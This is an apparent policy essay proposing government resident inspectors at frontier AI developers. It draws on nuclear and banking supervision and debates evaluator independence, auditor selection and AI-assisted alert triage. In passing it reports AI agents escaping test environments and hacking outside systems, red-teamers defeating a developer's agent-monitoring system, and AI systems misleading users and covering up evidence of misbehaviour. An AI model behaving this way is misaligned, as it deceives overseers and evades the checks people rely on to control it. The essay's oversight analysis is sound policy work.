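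Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A permanent public inspector would reduce the need for a subpoena, because the inspector could read the redacted pages and brief officials who have to keep them secret.

### Friends, future employers and funders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside frontier developers and compared the role to that of bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, strongly rejects the comparison. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

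Clustering itself does some harm to evaluators' independence. If METR were in Chicago, its staff would not share a building with people from the companies they review. But they would still share a job market with them, and a METR employee may one day apply for a job at a company she has criticised.

The evaluators' funding is also hard to separate from the companies. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly ended its direct funding tie to Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this is unproven.

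METR does not seem to need developers' cash. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, seven times CAISSI's appropriation for the year. But it does need developers' permission to enter, and a developer can withdraw that permission after a harsh report. This is probably a greater threat to METR's independence than the free tokens.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge of capture. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In November it questioned the company's threshold. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either criticism. But readers can't tell from a critical report which questions the evaluator chose not to ask.

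Gyges's claim about numbers is better supported. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Since October, six METR employees have had workspace, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities evaluators need, and says they shouldn't own shares in the company. It also names Accenture as an evaluator, although the consultancy has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

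On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

An evaluator on site can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final testing could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this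 kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because the agents attacked during an internal test, before any final check for release.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access achieves little if the evaluators have too few resources or the company ignores their findings when it makes decisions.

### A clearinghouse to choose the auditors

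Demand for auditors is about to rise sharply. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The six have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promises are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and let each company choose its own auditor.

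The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, supervise them, and assign them to developers who opted in. Those developers would pay fees to support the system. A firm could then publish a critical finding about OpenAI without worrying that OpenAI would hire a more lenient competitor the next year.

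There is good evidence that this can work in another industry. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. However, the rechecks may have caused much of the improvement, and a second team cannot easily repeat eleven weeks of interviews and confidential data analysis the way a second person can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

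The opt-in fee is a weakness because the developer that most needs an audit has the most reason not to opt in. A law could solve this by requiring developers to use an accredited auditor. California's new audit rules might be a starting point.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Perhaps a handful of organisations can audit frontier systems, and strict rules on social ties and funding might exclude several of them. Assigning auditors neutrally achieves little if only two are eligible, and it might end useful working relationships. METR, for example, could compare Anthropic's August report with earlier ones because it had reviewed those too. Accreditation might attract new firms by promising steady work, as the Federation hopes, but it could favour large consultancies that are good at paperwork. Testing methods change so quickly that a detailed standard could soon require the wrong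 tests.

Political control is another problem. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies, which makes private auditors more important. But a president who can pressure an agency could also pressure a federal clearinghouse over which auditors it accredits.

The credit rating industry is a discouraging precedent. Banks that issued bonds had long chosen and paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and many of the ratings proved far too generous in the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead, but Congress replaced that provision with a requirement to study the idea. Issuers still choose the agencies that rate their bonds.

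### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, began stationing inspectors at them in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It has long kept at least two inspectors at each operating site. There are more than 50 sites, so the programme needs over 100 people, most of whom live near plants far from Washington.

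A resident inspector might start the day by reading the overnight logs and visiting the control room. She attends the plant's morning meeting, then picks a repair or safety test to watch. Later she may walk along the pipes of a backup cooling system to check that each valve is in the right position, and read workers' fault reports. Specialists from a regional office visit to cover subjects such as fire protection. She cannot close the plant herself, but she can alert superiors who can order it shut.

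Federal rules require a nuclear plant to give the inspector stationed there free office space and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn colleagues that the inspector is coming. Amodei says AI evaluators need "employee-like access", which is much the same, except that a nuclear plant cannot withdraw the inspector's access.

The NRC has usually limited inspectors to seven years at one site so that they do not become too close to the people they watch. It also bars its staff from owning shares in the companies it regulates.

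An inspector who lives near a plant can still miss a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage grew, and the NRC's own review found that the agency had failed to connect the warning signs it already had.

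### Examiners inside the banks

The largest American banks have resident examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve. They read internal risk reports, sample loans and trades, and question managers, and they can order a bank to fix weaknesses. JPMorgan had about 110 of them in 2012, the New York Times reported, but none in the investment office that lost more than $6 billion that year. Similarly, an inspector stationed at an AI developer's headquarters could miss the one research team whose agents were escaping their test environments.

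The best-known evidence of regulatory capture comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed in 2009. He found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings.

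Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months but denied that her findings were the reason. The courts rejected her lawsuit without a trial. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published the recordings in 2014. They show supervisors being very cautious about challenging the bank. The recordings cover only one team, but they fit what Beim had heard from others.

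In a later, more straightforward case, a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman obtained confidential documents from an old colleague at the Fed, and both men pleaded guilty. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the RAISE Act office.

The Federal Reserve has since moved more decisions about the largest banks to a national committee, so a local team's relationship with one bank matters less. Examiners rotate between banks after several years. A 2004 law already required senior examiners to wait a year after leaving the Fed before working for a bank they had overseen, and in 2016 the Fed extended the rule to more of its staff.

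Nobody has a good measure of capture, so it is hard to say how much these changes reduced it. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 suggests that other weaknesses remain. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed. The San Francisco Fed, about 45 miles away, had identified many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei first called for slower development and embedded evaluators in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The plan would let the government block risky training and would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model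 to help build the next one.

Evaluators inside the company would make the other rules easier to enforce. If the law imposed a 90-day wait, an outsider would see only when a model was released to the public, but someone with access to internal systems could see when researchers started using it. METR's assessment includes the dates when most Anthropic employees got access to new models, which Brinsa considers some of its most useful information.

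Critics question who would control the arrangement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The two objections call for opposite remedies, because Karpf wants power to move from the companies to the public, while Sacks suspects that new rules would protect the leading company from competitors.

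Amodei's comparison with banks would be much more convincing if the evaluators worked for the government. METR can publish its views and leave, but a bank examiner can also demand documents, and the bank cannot remove her.

### Adapting the resident inspector to AI

Geographic clustering would make public inspection cheaper. With five to eight frontier developers and ten inspectors at each, the government would need 50 to 80 inspectors, fewer than the NRC stations at nuclear plants. At $250,000 each in pay and benefits, they would cost $12.5 million to $20 million a year. That is more than CAISI's appropriation but a very small fraction of the companies' revenue. The companies could cover it through compulsory fees, as nuclear plants do for most of the NRC's budget.

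Most of these inspectors could live in the Bay Area. Microsoft would need a team near Seattle, and American inspectors would have no automatic right to enter Google DeepMind's London office. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) observes that most advanced AI chips are in relatively few large data centres and that few researchers can advance the frontier. Both make it easier for a government to know where to look.

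Rotation would also be easier. An NRC inspector who reaches the time limit at her plant usually has to move her family to another town. An inspector in San Francisco could transfer from OpenAI to Anthropic without moving, so the government could rotate people every year or two. But she would also keep the same friends and probable future employers, so rotation would protect her independence less than it does at the NRC. A ban on joining any frontier developer for a year after leaving would help, but it would make the job harder to fill because it would cover most of the employers who want her skills.

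An inspector who has worked at two rivals also knows both companies' secrets. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without permission, but Goldman's case shows that friendship can lead someone to break such a rule. Developers would reasonably want records of every file an inspector opened.

An AI inspector's access would depend more on her computer account than on having a desk at the company. A nuclear inspector can see a valve, but an AI training run may take place in a data centre a thousand miles from the people who control it. An AI inspector would need to read test results, internal safety warnings and the logs of the company's own agents, and she would need the right to run tests. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An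 inspector with the right to read such warnings could at least have passed them on to the government.

Standards are the hardest part of nuclear inspection to copy. Each nuclear plant's licence sets specific operating limits, so an inspector can check readings against them. Frontier AI has no such limits, and any number Congress wrote into law might soon be out of date. Under a better law, each developer would have to set its own limits in advance, a public body would approve them, and inspectors would check whether the developer kept to them. The public body would need its own expertise in frontier AI.

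Inspectors' knowledge would go out of date too. To keep it current, they could alternate between a year inside a company and a year building evaluations at the federal testing centre, where they would see models from several developers. The rotation would also bring new inspectors to each company before either side became too comfortable with the other.

### Using AI to replace missing staff

AI could do some of the work that small agencies never get to. Suppose a developer's monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts a day. Two inspectors could read perhaps a few hundred, but a model could read them all overnight and pass on the 200 most worrying. It could also compare a company's quarterly reports to find promises the company had quietly dropped, and write the software for a new test. METR already used AI for much of its data analysis at Anthropic.

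It used Anthropic's own models, though. The best tools come from the companies an overseer would be checking, which creates a conflict of interest even if nobody cheats. A model might rate its own developer's safety claims too favourably, or miss a fault it shares with the model under review. Models can also deliberately mislead their users. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A developer could also withdraw the tool, or learn what an investigation was about from the questions inspectors typed into it.

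An agency could reduce these risks by using a rival company's model or by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Running its own model would keep its questions private, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. They are good enough to sort alerts, but probably not to find a subtle flaw in a new system.

Whatever tool they choose, inspectors have to measure its mistakes. They could hide 50 known serious cases among the alerts. If the tool finds 45, it misses about one in ten, at least among cases like those. They could also read a random 200 of the 9,800 alerts it dismissed. Finding nothing serious would be reassuring but not conclusive, because with a sample that small the true rate of serious cases could still be as high as about 1.5%, or nearly 150 missed cases a day. Someone also has to decide what counts as serious, and an agency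 with no experts could not prepare the test.

AI is also unlikely to close the gap between the overseer and the company. Developers use their newest models internally before anyone else can buy them, and have far more computing power to run them. If AI makes an inspector three times as productive and an Anthropic researcher five times as productive, the inspector falls further behind. AI is most useful to an agency that already has a few good people, because it lets them spend their time on the cases that need judgement.

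The main constraint on outside evaluators is legal access, since a developer decides whether they may enter and can redact what they learn. The second is their dependence on the industry, which clustering makes worse by putting evaluators and developers' staff in the same buildings and social circles. METR's staff can reach Anthropic's office from Berkeley in under an hour, so distance is not an obstacle for them. Public inspectors could be equally close, but Congress has given no agency the power to send them.
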